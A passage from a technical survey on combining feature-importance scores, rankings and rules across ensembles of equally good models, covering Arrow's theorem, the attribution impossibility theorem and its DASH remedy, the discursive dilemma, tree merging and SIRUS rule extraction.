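Paillard and colleagues tested the theory on three standard formulas, called Friedman 1, the G-function and Ishigami. Each data set had 20 features, many with no real effect, and as much noise as signal. The features were independent in Friedman 1 and had a correlation of 0.3 in the other two, which gave the models little freedom to shift weight between features. The main comparison used 512 cases, small neural networks trained on resampled data, and 100 random seeds. They estimated the true scores from 100,000 cases.

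On all three data sets, LOCO scores from the ensemble had a lower squared error than the averaged scores and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The ensemble also predicted better. Paillard and colleagues split the error of the scores on Friedman 1 into bias and variance. Averaging the members' scores sometimes gave a lower variance than scoring the ensemble, but its bias was large enough to make the total error higher. With permutation importance, the ensemble again predicted much better, but its scores were barely more accurate.

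With large samples and no noise, both the neural networks and the random forests fit the three formulas almost perfectly, so the benchmarks contain hardly any error from using too simple a model class. This makes the benchmarks good evidence about flexible models trained on limited data, but weaker evidence about short, readable surrogates.

Paillard and colleagues used data on 50 genes from 572 breast cancer patients. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the cancer's subtype, and Paillard's team shuffled the other 40 across patients, so the right answer was partly known. They built ensembles of ten neural networks or ten logistic regressions. In the ranked lists, LOCO on the ensemble recovered the ten known genes sooner than the averaged scores did.

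The largest study used data from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a health research database, to predict body mass index from 2,922 blood proteins. Paillard and colleagues kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations with body mass index. They then trained ten gradient-boosted tree models (LightGBM) with widely varying settings on resampled data. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with a mean of 54% for the single models.

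Both procedures gave high LOCO scores to proteins with known links to obesity, including leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. They differed on two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. The ensemble scored both as clearly important, while the error bars of the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. Earlier research links IGFBP-2 to protection against obesity, so the ensemble's result is plausible. But nobody knows the true scores in this data set, and the wide range of settings probably made some members weak. An analyst using a strict tolerance might have excluded those members, which would probably have reduced the difference between the procedures.

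### Which model the scores describe

These results concern importance in the population, so they do not show that the ensemble's scores describe any member. In the two-copy example, the first member's permutation scores are (8, 2). The mean model's scores of (0.5, 0.5) differ from these by as much as 7.5, while the averaged scores of (5, 5) differ by at most 3. The averaged scores are closer to both members, but no faithful linear surrogate has them. The mean model is a faithful linear surrogate, though neither training run produced it.

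For surrogates, the best possible predictor is the network itself, so a surrogate's excess risk is its mismatch with the network. The tolerance limits this mismatch for the members, but not for the models that LOCO trains without the feature.

In the two-copy example, the network's own permutation scores are (2, 0), and computing them requires no surrogate. Neither (0.5, 0.5) nor (5, 5) is close to these scores, and both give the unused second column as much importance as the first. LOCO scores are harder to check against the network because they require retraining it without the feature.

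### What mean absolute attributions hide

Mean absolute SHAP already averages over cases before any averaging over models. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examined what this first average loses by comparing the ranking it produces with three others, based on the range of a feature's attributions, the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest attributions.

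One of their models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP and second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours scored lower, at 0.43, yet were among the top three for 34%. Someone reading the usual ranking, by mean absolute SHAP, could easily conclude that capital gain matters for most people.

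Okeson and colleagues then interviewed seven developers experienced with such tools. Each saw the usual ranking first and all four rankings afterwards. Five of the seven said they would look into features on which the rankings disagreed. One developer traced capital gain's high position to outliers. Another, working with medical data, noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and suggested missing or wrong entries. As Okeson and colleagues had hoped, the developers became less certain about what the models had learned, but several worried about the extra time. The sample was small and everyone saw the rankings in the same order, so the interviews show how developers can use the extra rankings but not how often they would.

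Averaging over surrogates can hide still more. If a feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, averaged over ten surrogates, every surrogate could be giving it an attribution of 1 or −1 for every applicant, or nine surrogates could be ignoring it while the tenth gives it an attribution of 100 for one applicant in ten and 0 for the rest. An analyst can tell these cases apart by calculating, for each surrogate, the share of applicants for whom the feature is in the top three.

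## Combining feature rankings

Analysts often convert each surrogate's importance scores into a ranking and combine the rankings instead of the scores. Rankings have no units, so differences in scale between surrogates don't matter. But rankings discard the size of the gaps between scores. Combining rankings by majority vote on each pair of features can also produce a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, which averaging scores cannot do.

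### Three rules on one example

Add a third copy of income to the two-copy example, so that $x_1=x_2=x_3$ for every applicant. With a tolerance of zero, the weights of a faithful linear surrogate must again sum to 1. Three training runs produce these surrogates:

| Surrogate | Weights on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Ranking of the features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1/6, 3/6, 2/6 | 2, 3, 1 |
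| C | 2/6, 1/6, 3/6 | 3, 1, 2 |

Mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance rank the features the same way because the three columns have the same spread, so a larger weight means a larger score.

The mean-rank rule averages each feature's position over the surrogates and ranks the feature with the lowest average first. It gives the same order as the Borda count, in which a feature earns one point for every feature below it in each surrogate's ranking. In an example with three surrogates and three features, feature 1 has positions 1, 3 and 2. The other two features also take each position once, so all three have a mean rank of 2 and tie.

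Pairwise majority ranks one feature above another if more than half of the surrogates do. Surrogates A and C rank feature 1 above feature 2, A and B rank 2 above 3, and B and C rank 3 above 1, so the result is a Condorcet cycle. No three numbers can have this order, so no model of any class can have feature scores that match the aggregate ranking.

Kemeny's rule, from the mathematician John Kemeny, considers every possible order and picks the one with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a member ranks a pair the other way round. The order 1, 2, 3 disagrees with A on no pairs and with B and C on two each, for a total of four. The rankings of B and C also have four disagreements each, and the remaining three orders have five. The members' own rankings therefore tie, and the analyst has to pick one arbitrarily.

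The mean-rank tie is realisable, because the mean model has weights of 1/3 each, but no member ranks the features equally. Any order the analyst picks under Kemeny's rule is exactly representative here, but this is not always the case. Suppose three surrogates rank six features in the order 1 to 6, except that one swaps features 1 and 2, another swaps 3 and 4, and the last swaps 5 and 6. Two of the three surrogates keep each of these pairs in numerical order, so all three rules return the order 1 to 6, which no member has.

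Realisability doesn't narrow the choice between orders much in this setting, because each order of the three copied columns comes from some faithful surrogate. For example, the surrogate with weights 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which none of the runs produced, gives the order 3, 2, 1.

Analysts also combine lists of the top few features by keeping either every feature on any list (the union) or only those on all of them (the intersection). The top-one lists of A, B and C are {1}, {2} and {3}, so their union contains every feature and their intersection is empty. The same is true of the top-two lists, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Each feature is on two of those three lists, so a majority vote would put all three features in the top two. The lists from Bensmail's refits of a gene panel also had an empty intersection.

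### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has a defect. His theorem concerns voters who rank at least three options and a rule that turns their rankings into one. Here the surrogates are the voters and the features are the options. No rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- Whatever rankings the voters submit, the rule returns a proper ranking, which may contain ties but no cycles.
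- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- The result's order of any two options depends only on how each voter orders those two. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose order of any two options the result always follows.

Pairwise majority does not always produce a proper ranking, as the cycle shows, but it meets the other requirements. Mean rank violates independence. If surrogate B's weights were 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6 instead, feature 3 would move from second place to last in B's ranking. B would still rank feature 2 above feature 1, and A and C would be unchanged. But the mean ranks of features 1, 2 and 3 would become 1.67, 2 and 2.33, so feature 1 would rank above feature 2 instead of tying with it.

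Kemeny's rule also violates independence. Suppose two surrogates have A's ranking, three have B's and two have C's. Four of the seven rank feature 1 above feature 2, but Kemeny's order is 2, 3, 1. If the three surrogates with B's ranking moved feature 3 to last place, the order would become 1, 2, 3. Features 1 and 2 would trade places although no surrogate had changed its order of the two.

Always reporting surrogate A's ranking violates only Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, which requires that no single voter always determine the result. This would be unacceptable in an election, but surrogates, unlike voters, aren't owed any influence over the result, and the reported ranking is at least true of A.

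Kemeny's rule is well justified when the rankings are noisy copies of one true order. If each ranking independently orders each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, Kemeny's order is the most likely to be the true one. Rankings from equally faithful surrogates don't fit this description, because each is exactly right about its own surrogate.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use the orders alone. Averaging importance scores avoids the theorem because it also uses the sizes of the scores, which requires a common scale. The result is always a proper ranking, and the order of two features depends only on their own scores. But if the analyst first divides each model's scores by that model's largest score, a third feature can change the order of the other two.

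### Mean ranks in practice

LIME alters the input at random, so it can give different coefficients each time it explains the same case. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) ran LIME many times, ranked the coefficients of each run from smallest to largest, and averaged the ranks. Because they ranked signed coefficients, a feature that counts strongly against the prediction ranks below a feature with no effect.

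In one experiment, Schulz and colleagues explained an image classifier that averages five neural networks, with each image split into eight regions. They report each region's mean rank and its ordinal consensus, which is 1 when all runs give the region the same rank, around 0.5 when its ranks are spread evenly, and near 0 when the runs split between the top and bottom ranks. When each run used only a few altered images, the mean ranks bunched together. With more images per run, the mean ranks spread out over the range from 1 to 8 and consensus rose, because the runs were fitting more similar data. Adding more runs made the estimates of overall agreement more precise but did not raise agreement.

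Another experiment kept the altered images fixed and took each output from one of the five networks, chosen at random. The regions with the highest and lowest coefficients stayed the same, but the order of the others was unclear. This test isolates the disagreement between the networks, but each surrogate imitates a mixture of all five, so its ranking doesn't explain any one of them.

Laberge and colleagues computed mean ranks for five networks, four of which rank $x_2$ above the equally important $x_1$. On a scale where the top feature scores 3, $x_2$ had a mean rank of 2.8 and $x_1$ had 2.2. Ordinal consensus was 0.87 for both, which looks like near-certainty. They consider this too optimistic because the fifth network, which ranks $x_1$ first, also fits the data well. They also prove that mean ranks preserve every ordering on which all good models agree, and they would report only those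 orderings, leaving the other pairs unranked.

Sessa, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Rashomon Effect through ranking aggregation*, train many models, keep those above an accuracy threshold, rank the features in each, and combine the rankings into one. Possible rules for combining them include Borda's, Condorcet's and Kemeny's, which chooses the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to the models' rankings.

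Two of their simulated tests show how a single ranking can overstate the differences between features. In one, the outcome is a linear formula in ten features, five of which have a coefficient of 1. In the other, two of the six features play identical roles. In both cases the correct ranking contains ties, so a strict order of those features would be spurious.

The accuracy threshold also affects which rankings are combined. For the linear formula, Sessa and colleagues used thresholds of 94% and 89% of the variance explained. If the features are independent, the best model explains about 99%, a model without feature 7 (coefficient 0.5) explains 96%, and one without feature 8 (coefficient 0.8) explains 92%. The 89% threshold therefore includes models that rank feature 8 below feature 7, which the 94% threshold would exclude.

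Sessa and colleagues also tested the approach on 506 Boston neighbourhoods, with six models that explained 88% to 92% of the variance in house prices. All six were ensembles of trees, so their consensus may not hold for other kinds of model that predict equally well. They acknowledge that a reliable consensus depends heavily on the rule used to combine the rankings, and that they do not address explanation multiplicity.

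Even rules that score positions can disagree. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines the rankings that LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchor gave for one random forest. It scores each position by the inverse square of the rank, so first place gets 1, second place 1/4 and third place 1/9, and it weights the methods by quality. Suppose the weights are equal, and one method ranks three features in the order 1, 2, 3 while the other two rank them 3, 2, 1. Feature 1 then scores 1.22 and feature 2 scores 0.75, because one first place counts for more than three second places. Averaging the ranks instead puts feature 2 ahead of feature 1, with a mean rank of 2 against 2.33.

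### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that the problem lies in what people want from a ranking and would remain under any rule. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers. It studies models trained on recorded outcomes, but the main theorem uses only the models' importance scores, so it holds for surrogates as well. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the score of feature $j$ in model $f$, for instance its mean absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

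- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model gives $j$ the higher score and another gives $k$ the higher score. No ranking can then be faithful to every model, stable and complete. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features higher, say $j$. Because it is stable, it does the same for every model, including the one that gives $k$ the higher score. But faithfulness to that model requires $k$ above $j$, a contradiction. In the example of the copied columns, surrogates A and B are enough to rule out such a ranking, because they disagree about features 1 and 2.

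Caraker and colleagues compare their theorem with Arrow's and conclude that the resemblance is only an analogy. Arrow's rule may use all the rankings together, whereas theirs must agree with each model separately. They call the common core of the two results a one-line observation.

The proof does not need completeness. A ranking faithful to A must put feature 1 above feature 2, and a ranking faithful to B must put 2 above 1. No single ranking can do both, whether or not it has to order every pair. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions are the right ones.

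Completeness matters only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may leave features unordered but may not put them in an order that conflicts with the model's. A ranking that leaves features 1 and 2 unordered is then faithful to both A and B. The paper's remedy depends on this weaker definition.

### How often equally good models disagree

The theorem applies only where good models rank features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues measured how common this is in 77 public data sets. They trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each data set, using different random seeds, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP. They called a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the pair in the less common order. Of the 77 data sets, 71 had at least one pair correlated above 0.5, and 52 (68%)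 had at least one unstable pair.

A data set counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair that hardly matters to the model, so the figure does not measure how often the leading features change places. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones. Part of that difference must come from data sets with more features having more pairs to test.

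Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. For a pair at the 10% threshold, they give the chance of detection as about 60% in one place and 32% in another. Their appendix supports 32%, and gives 60% for a pair whose less common order has a probability of 15%. Pairs below the threshold can also be counted as unstable by chance. This happens 7.5% of the time when the less common order has a probability of 5%. If a data set had ten such pairs and they behaved independently, it would count as unstable about half the time.

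Correlation alone doesn't make a pair's ranking unstable. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places between models 48% of the time, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped only 2% of the time because one feature clearly mattered more. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, three pairs of correlated features never swapped. It is less clear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. For simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's tables gives a disagreement rate of 48% and another gives 0%.

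In a simulated lending study, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on 10,000 applications with five correlated income features. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model was used.

### DASH and the scoring of ties

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains several models, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each, and averages these values across models. If two features are interchangeable and each ranks higher equally often, their averages are equal and DASH reports a tie. In the example, each copied column has an average weight of 1/3, so all three tie.

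One more training run can break an exact tie. If another run returned A's weights again, the averages would be 9/24, 8/24 and 7/24, and the features would no longer be tied. Caraker and colleagues therefore divide the average difference in scores for each pair of features by its standard error, and treat the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96. With two copies of A and one each of B and C, the average difference between features 1 and 2 is 0.042 and its standard error is 0.125. The ratio is 0.33, so the pair still ties.

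By the paper's own definition, however, a tie is unfaithful to every model that gives the two features different scores. Caraker and colleagues don't count it that way. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the probability that a ranking puts two features in the opposite order to a randomly chosen model, and only if the ranking gives them an order at all. A tie always scores 0. The following table applies both standards to features 1 and 2 in surrogates A, B and C:

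| Reported order | Unfaithfulness by the paper's measure | Surrogates to which it is unfaithful by the paper's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above 2 | 1/3 | B |
| 2 above 1 | 2/3 | A and C |
| Tie | 0 | A, B and C |

For two perfectly interchangeable features, any fixed order disagrees with half of the models. A tie is unfaithful to practically all of them by definition, yet it gets the best possible score on the unfaithfulness measure. The paper's claim that DASH has zero unfaithfulness on such pairs therefore shows only that DASH ties them. A method that tied every feature would also score zero, although it would fail the paper's separate test of whether features with different average importance stay in the right order.

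An analyst can correctly report a tie by saying that the three surrogates together give no basis for ordering the features. Saying that the features matter equally would be a claim about a model, and it is false of A, B and C. Caraker and colleagues suggest calling such features "interchangeable contributors", which describes the data well because any one of the columns could replace the others. But the term does not fit surrogate A, in which raising $x_1$ alone has three times the effect of raising $x_3$ alone.

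A DASH ranking, like other rankings based on averaged importance scores, can differ from the mean model's ranking. Suppose two surrogates of the three copied columns have weights (2, 0.5, −1.5) and (−2, 0.5, 2.5). Both are faithful, and their average absolute weights are 2, 0.5 and 2, so DASH ranks $x_1$ joint first with $x_3$. The mean model has weights (0, 0.5, 0.5), so it does not use $x_1$, although both surrogates rely on it heavily.

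### How many models DASH needs

If the average gap between two features' scores is $\Delta$ and the gap's standard deviation across models is $\sigma$, an average over $M$ models has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt M$. With roughly normal scores, it puts the features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 5% when $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ reaches 1.645, which gives

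$$M_{\min}=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Ranking two features reliably takes about 22 models when the gap between them is 0.35 standard deviations and about 120 when it is 0.15. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough.

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models and say that this reduces disagreement between repeated rankings to below 1%, but several of their own results show more disagreement. In one simulation, the rate was 3% to 4% with 25 models, compared with 16% to 19% for single models. Two monthly bill amounts in a credit card default data set still swapped order 16% of the time, and two breast cancer measurements with a correlation of 0.98 did so 30% of the time.

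For the breast cancer pair, the rate fell to zero with ensembles of 50. That result is probably an artefact, since the formula requires about 120 models and only 50 existed. If Caraker and colleagues drew them without replacement, every ensemble of 50 contained the same models, so the results could not differ between ensembles.

To save computation, they suggest starting with 5 models, going to 10 if some pairs look unstable, and using 25 only for borderline pairs. They estimate that this takes about 12 models per data set on average. They also prove that if scores are normally distributed, the mean is the most precise unbiased estimate of a feature's average score. A median would then take about 57% more models to be equally precise, but a few badly trained models would distort it less than the mean.

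An order that passes the test may still be wrong for many of the models. By the paper's formula, if a pair just reaches 1.96 with 25 models, about 35% of single models rank the two features in the opposite order. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts this by giving a rate of about 2.5% or less for pairs that pass. The test shows that the order of the averages is probably not due to chance. With enough models, it will pass pairs even when the models are split almost evenly on their order.

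### The reply that the target is a population

Caraker and colleagues reply that a ranking can explain either what one model learned or what a class of models learns. They associate faithfulness with the first purpose and stability with the second, and they intend DASH for the second. They add that people debugging a deployed model should report its own SHAP values and warn that the order of correlated features may change after retraining.

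This answers the objection for claims about the averages, as it does for any summary of a set of models. But we then cannot claim that a DASH ranking is faithful to the individual models, so a score of zero for unfaithfulness should not count in its favour. The deployed model may not be one of the models that DASH averages.

The population also depends on how the analyst trains the models. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings, so averaging them would have had no effect. A fuller version of DASH varies the training settings and selects models that use different features, which produces a different population and possibly a different ranking.

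## Voting on rules and yes-or-no statements

Pairwise majority voting can produce a cycle because each vote ranks two features without regard to the others. For the same reason, voting separately on logically connected yes-or-no statements about a model, such as "the model uses income" or "the tree splits on debt first", can produce an inconsistent set of statements.

### A majority that contradicts itself

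Suppose that low income and high debt always go together in the recorded loan applications, and that the network refuses exactly the applicants who have them. Three surrogates reproduce all of its decisions. Surrogate A refuses people who have both a low income and high debt, B refuses everyone with a low income, and C refuses everyone with high debt. An analyst asks three questions about each surrogate and reports the majority's answers:

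| | Uses income? | Uses debt? | Uses both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | yes | yes | yes |
| Surrogate B | yes | no | no |
| Surrogate C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority answers in the last row are that the model uses income, uses debt, and does not use both. Each surrogate's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other, so no model of any class could have them.

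The contradiction arises because the two majorities contain different surrogates. A and B use income, A and C use debt, and only A uses both. With three features, there can be no surrogate that belongs to every majority. If one surrogate uses income and debt, another uses income and age, and the third uses debt and age, then a majority uses each feature, but the vote that the model doesn't use all three is unanimous.

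Voting on decisions avoids the problem in this example. Only B refuses an applicant with a low income and little debt, and only C refuses one with a good income and high debt. The majority therefore refuses only applicants with both a low income and high debt, as A does. The vote defines a model that uses both features.

Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma. Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to it in 1986 in their work on courts, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example from the legal literature, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One of three judges accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each point then has the support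 of two judges, but two judges also reject liability.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A different threshold, such as one third or three quarters, might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no threshold does. Their theorem covers two or more members who judge at least two basic statements, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. Three conditions concern the voting rule:

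- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of members' answers, as long as each member's own answers are logically in order.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of answers.
- Systematicity: the result for a statement depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every statement.

The other three concern the result:

- Completeness: it accepts every statement or its negation.
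- Consistency: it never accepts both a statement and its negation.
- Deductive closure: it accepts everything that follows logically from what it accepts.

No rule can meet all six. The example in the table above proves this for three members. "Uses income", "uses debt" and "does not use both" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule's decision on each statement can depend only on the number of supporters, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, "uses both" follows from the first two and contradicts the last. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "uses both", but that implies "uses income", which it has rejected.

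For larger odd groups, the proof adds pairs of members, with each pair giving each of the three statements one more supporter. For even groups, it splits the members equally between "uses both" and its negation, so the rule must accept both statements or neither. The theorem resembles Arrow's, and List and Pettit compare the two in a companion paper.

By the theorem, any rule of this kind fails for some combination of answers, though not necessarily for every one. Fidelity doesn't prevent such failures, because the three surrogates above match the network perfectly on the recorded applications.

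### What each way out costs

List and Pettit examine what a group gains by dropping each condition. The drawbacks of dropping each one are different for surrogates than for judges or voters.

An analyst who drops systematicity can vote on some statements and deduce the others. Voting first on the premises, "uses income" and "uses debt", leads to the conclusion that the model uses both, which is true of A. The result of this procedure is consistent, but it may not represent the surrogates. In the example with three features, the procedure describes a model that uses all three, and none of the surrogates does.

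The result also depends on which statements the analyst treats as premises. If the premises are "uses income" and "uses exactly one of the two features", each gets two votes, so the result is that the model uses income alone, as B does. The premises "uses debt" and "uses exactly one" give C. All three pairs of premises are logically independent, as the procedure requires, and each pair selects a different surrogate. List and Pettit note that nothing in the statements themselves marks some as premises, and people often disagree about which to treat that way.

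Voting on the conclusion first gives "does not use both", by two votes to one. This leaves open whether the model uses income, debt or neither. To settle this, the analyst has to overrule the majority on at least one feature, and the votes for the two features are equal, so they don't show which one to overrule. The procedure therefore doesn't give a loan officer the reasons needed for a refusal.

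Dropping completeness means leaving some questions unanswered. With $k$ statements, counting a statement and its negation as one, the analyst accepts only answers that more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members support. List and Pettit report that the accepted answers can then never conflict. At least one member supports all of them, because fewer than $1/k$ of the members reject any given accepted answer and there are at most $k$ such answers, so the members who reject at least one are fewer than the whole group.

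This is a strong guarantee, but it may leave few statements to report. Each answer in the table has exactly two thirds of the votes but needs more than two thirds, so the analyst reports nothing. With 20 statements and 100 surrogates, an answer needs 96 votes.

Dropping universal domain means voting only when the members' answers have a suitable pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) uses unidimensional alignment, which requires that the members can be placed in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it all stand at one end. For example, one surrogate might use income, another income and debt, and a third income, debt and age. In that order, they meet the condition, and the majority agrees with the middle surrogate on every statement. With any odd number of members that meet the condition, the majority's answers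 are those of the middle member, so the aggregate is exactly representative.

Surrogates A, B and C cannot be ordered this way, because the first two questions require A to be between B and C, while the last requires A to be at an end. An analyst can check for alignment before voting, but surrogates that rely on interchangeable features in different proportions are likely to fail the check.

Dropping anonymity lets one member's answers decide everything. For surrogates, this is as acceptable as reporting a single member's ranking. The section on returning an actual model covers the theorem about rules that always return one of their inputs. List and Pettit find the two remaining options unattractive: giving up consistency or giving up deductive closure. An analyst who publishes the last row of the table without checking it has in effect chosen one of these options.

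### Trees that fail when merged

Decision trees are sets of connected statements, so merging them split by split carries the same risk. Suppose a network receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and computes their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A third column, $b_2$, is a copy of $b$. Neither $a$ nor $b$ alone helps to predict the output, so an algorithm that picks the best single split has no good reason to prefer any feature at the root, and retraining may change its choice. Four trees reproduce the network perfectly:

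| | First split (root) | Second split, in both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | $a$ | $b$ |
| Tree 2 | $a$ | $b_2$ |
| Tree 3 | $b$ | $a$ |
| Tree 4 | $b_2$ | $a$ |
| Plurality vote | $a$ | $a$ |

At each position, $a$ has two votes and the other features have one each, so the merged tree splits on $a$ and then on $a$ again. The leaves of all four trees output 0, 1, 1 and 0 from left to right, so the merged tree's leaves do too. An input with $a=0$ goes left twice and gets 0, and an input with $a=1$ goes right twice and also gets 0. The merged tree therefore always outputs 0, which is right half the time if all combinations of the bits are equally common.

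The merged tree exists, so this aggregate is consistent, unlike the contradictory answers about income and debt. But it is not realisable under any reasonable tolerance, because no tree with these splits can match the network. As before, the cause is that the votes for $a$ at the second position come from trees 3 and 4, which do not have $a$ at the root.

Treating $b$ and $b_2$ as one feature does not solve the problem, because both votes then end in a tie, and breaking both ties in favour of $a$ gives the same useless tree. Choosing the root first and then counting only the trees with that root does work. Trees 1 and 2 use $b$ and $b_2$ for the second split, and either choice gives a perfect tree.

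Published methods for merging trees compare whole trees instead of voting on each position. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes born-again tree methods, which build a single tree meant to replicate an ensemble's behaviour. Another method, the artificial representative tree (ART), starts at the root and repeatedly adds the split that brings the new tree closest to the trees of a random forest. The distance between trees can depend, for example, on which features they use.

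Distance alone would not be enough in the XOR example. If distance is the number of features that one tree uses and another doesn't, a tree that uses only $a$ differs from each of the four trees by one feature, for a total distance of 4. A tree that uses $a$ and $b$ matches trees 1 and 3 and differs from trees 2 and 4 by two features each, so its total is also 4, even though it predicts perfectly and the first tree is useless. The tie doesn't stop ART, because it continues to split when the distance stays the same, provided that prediction improves enough.

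Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared ART with 11 other ways of simplifying a random forest, in 11 simulated settings and on 67 real or benchmark data sets. ART consistently gave the most compact models, but other methods predicted better. SLIM, which fits a tree with a small linear formula at each end point, was the strongest for regression. inTrees, which extracts rules from the forest and arranges them in an ordered list, was the strongest for classification. The first rule that fits a case decides the output, and a default covers cases that fit none, so overlapping rules can't give a case two answers.

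### Counting whole rules across a forest

Trees 1 and 3 test their conditions in a different order but contain the same four complete rules, such as "if $a=0$ and $b=1$, output 1". Voting on complete rules keeps together conditions that a vote on single splits would separate.

SIRUS (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) selects rules by how often they appear in a random forest. It grows the forest, usually with several thousand trees, and treats the path to every node as a rule. Each rule returns one value for the cases that meet its conditions and another for the rest. SIRUS keeps the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees, removes those it can derive from more frequent ones, and averages the outputs of the remaining rules.

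The trees can split a numerical feature only at about ten fixed points. Without this restriction, two trees might split income at 30,100 and 30,250, and SIRUS would count these as two different rules.

In the XOR example, the rule "if $a=0$ and $b=1$" returns 1 when its condition holds and 1/3 otherwise, because one of the other three combinations has an output of 1. Averaging the four complete rules on $a$ and $b$ gives 2/3 when the network outputs 1 and 1/3 when it outputs 0. A cut-off at one half gives the right decision for every input, but the average itself is always off by 1/3.

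On data about 887 Titanic passengers, SIRUS returned seven rules. One gives men a 19% chance of survival and women 74%. Another gives first- and second-class passengers 56% and everyone else 24%. These two rules conflict for a woman in third class, who gets 74% from one and 24% from the other, but SIRUS averages all seven rules into a single prediction for her. The rule list had an error (1 minus the AUC) of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for a random forest.

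Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with other methods on 19 public data sets. They measured stability by training each method ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and computing the share of rules that two resulting lists have in common. The table shows four of the data sets, with RuleFit, an earlier method that selects rules by how much they improve the fit:

| Data set | Error of forest | Error of single tree | Error of RuleFit | Error of SIRUS | Stability of single tree | Stability of RuleFit | Stability of SIRUS |
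|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Heart disease (Statlog) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Liver disorders | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

SIRUS had the best average rank for stability across the 19 data sets, and its lists were usually shorter than RuleFit's, but RuleFit was more accurate on average. On the liver data, SIRUS did worse than a single tree, so a stable rule list can still be a poor model. The stability test was also mild, because any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their cases. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numerical outcomes and reports a similar gain in stability, with accuracy comparable to that of other rule methods.

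Bénard and colleagues also proved that two runs on separate samples return the same list with a probability that approaches 1 as the samples grow. One assumption is that every combination of feature values is possible, which excludes copied columns. On a data set from semiconductor manufacturing, SIRUS kept rules that appeared in more than 4% of trees. If a rule on one sensor appeared in 6% of trees, an exact copy of that sensor could split the rule into two versions that each appeared in 3%. SIRUS would then drop both, even if the model's accuracy depended on the rule.

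### Successors that also select for accuracy

SIRUS selects rules only by how often they appear, so it may choose frequent rules that predict poorly together. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) starts with about a thousand candidate rules from a forest and searches for the set of 15 with the lowest error whose combined frequency is above a chosen minimum. On one galaxy data set, with nine rules per list, SIRUS explained 74% of the variance, and two of its rules appeared in all five trials. RuleFit explained 85% but had no rules that appeared in all five, while MOSS explained 83% and had four.

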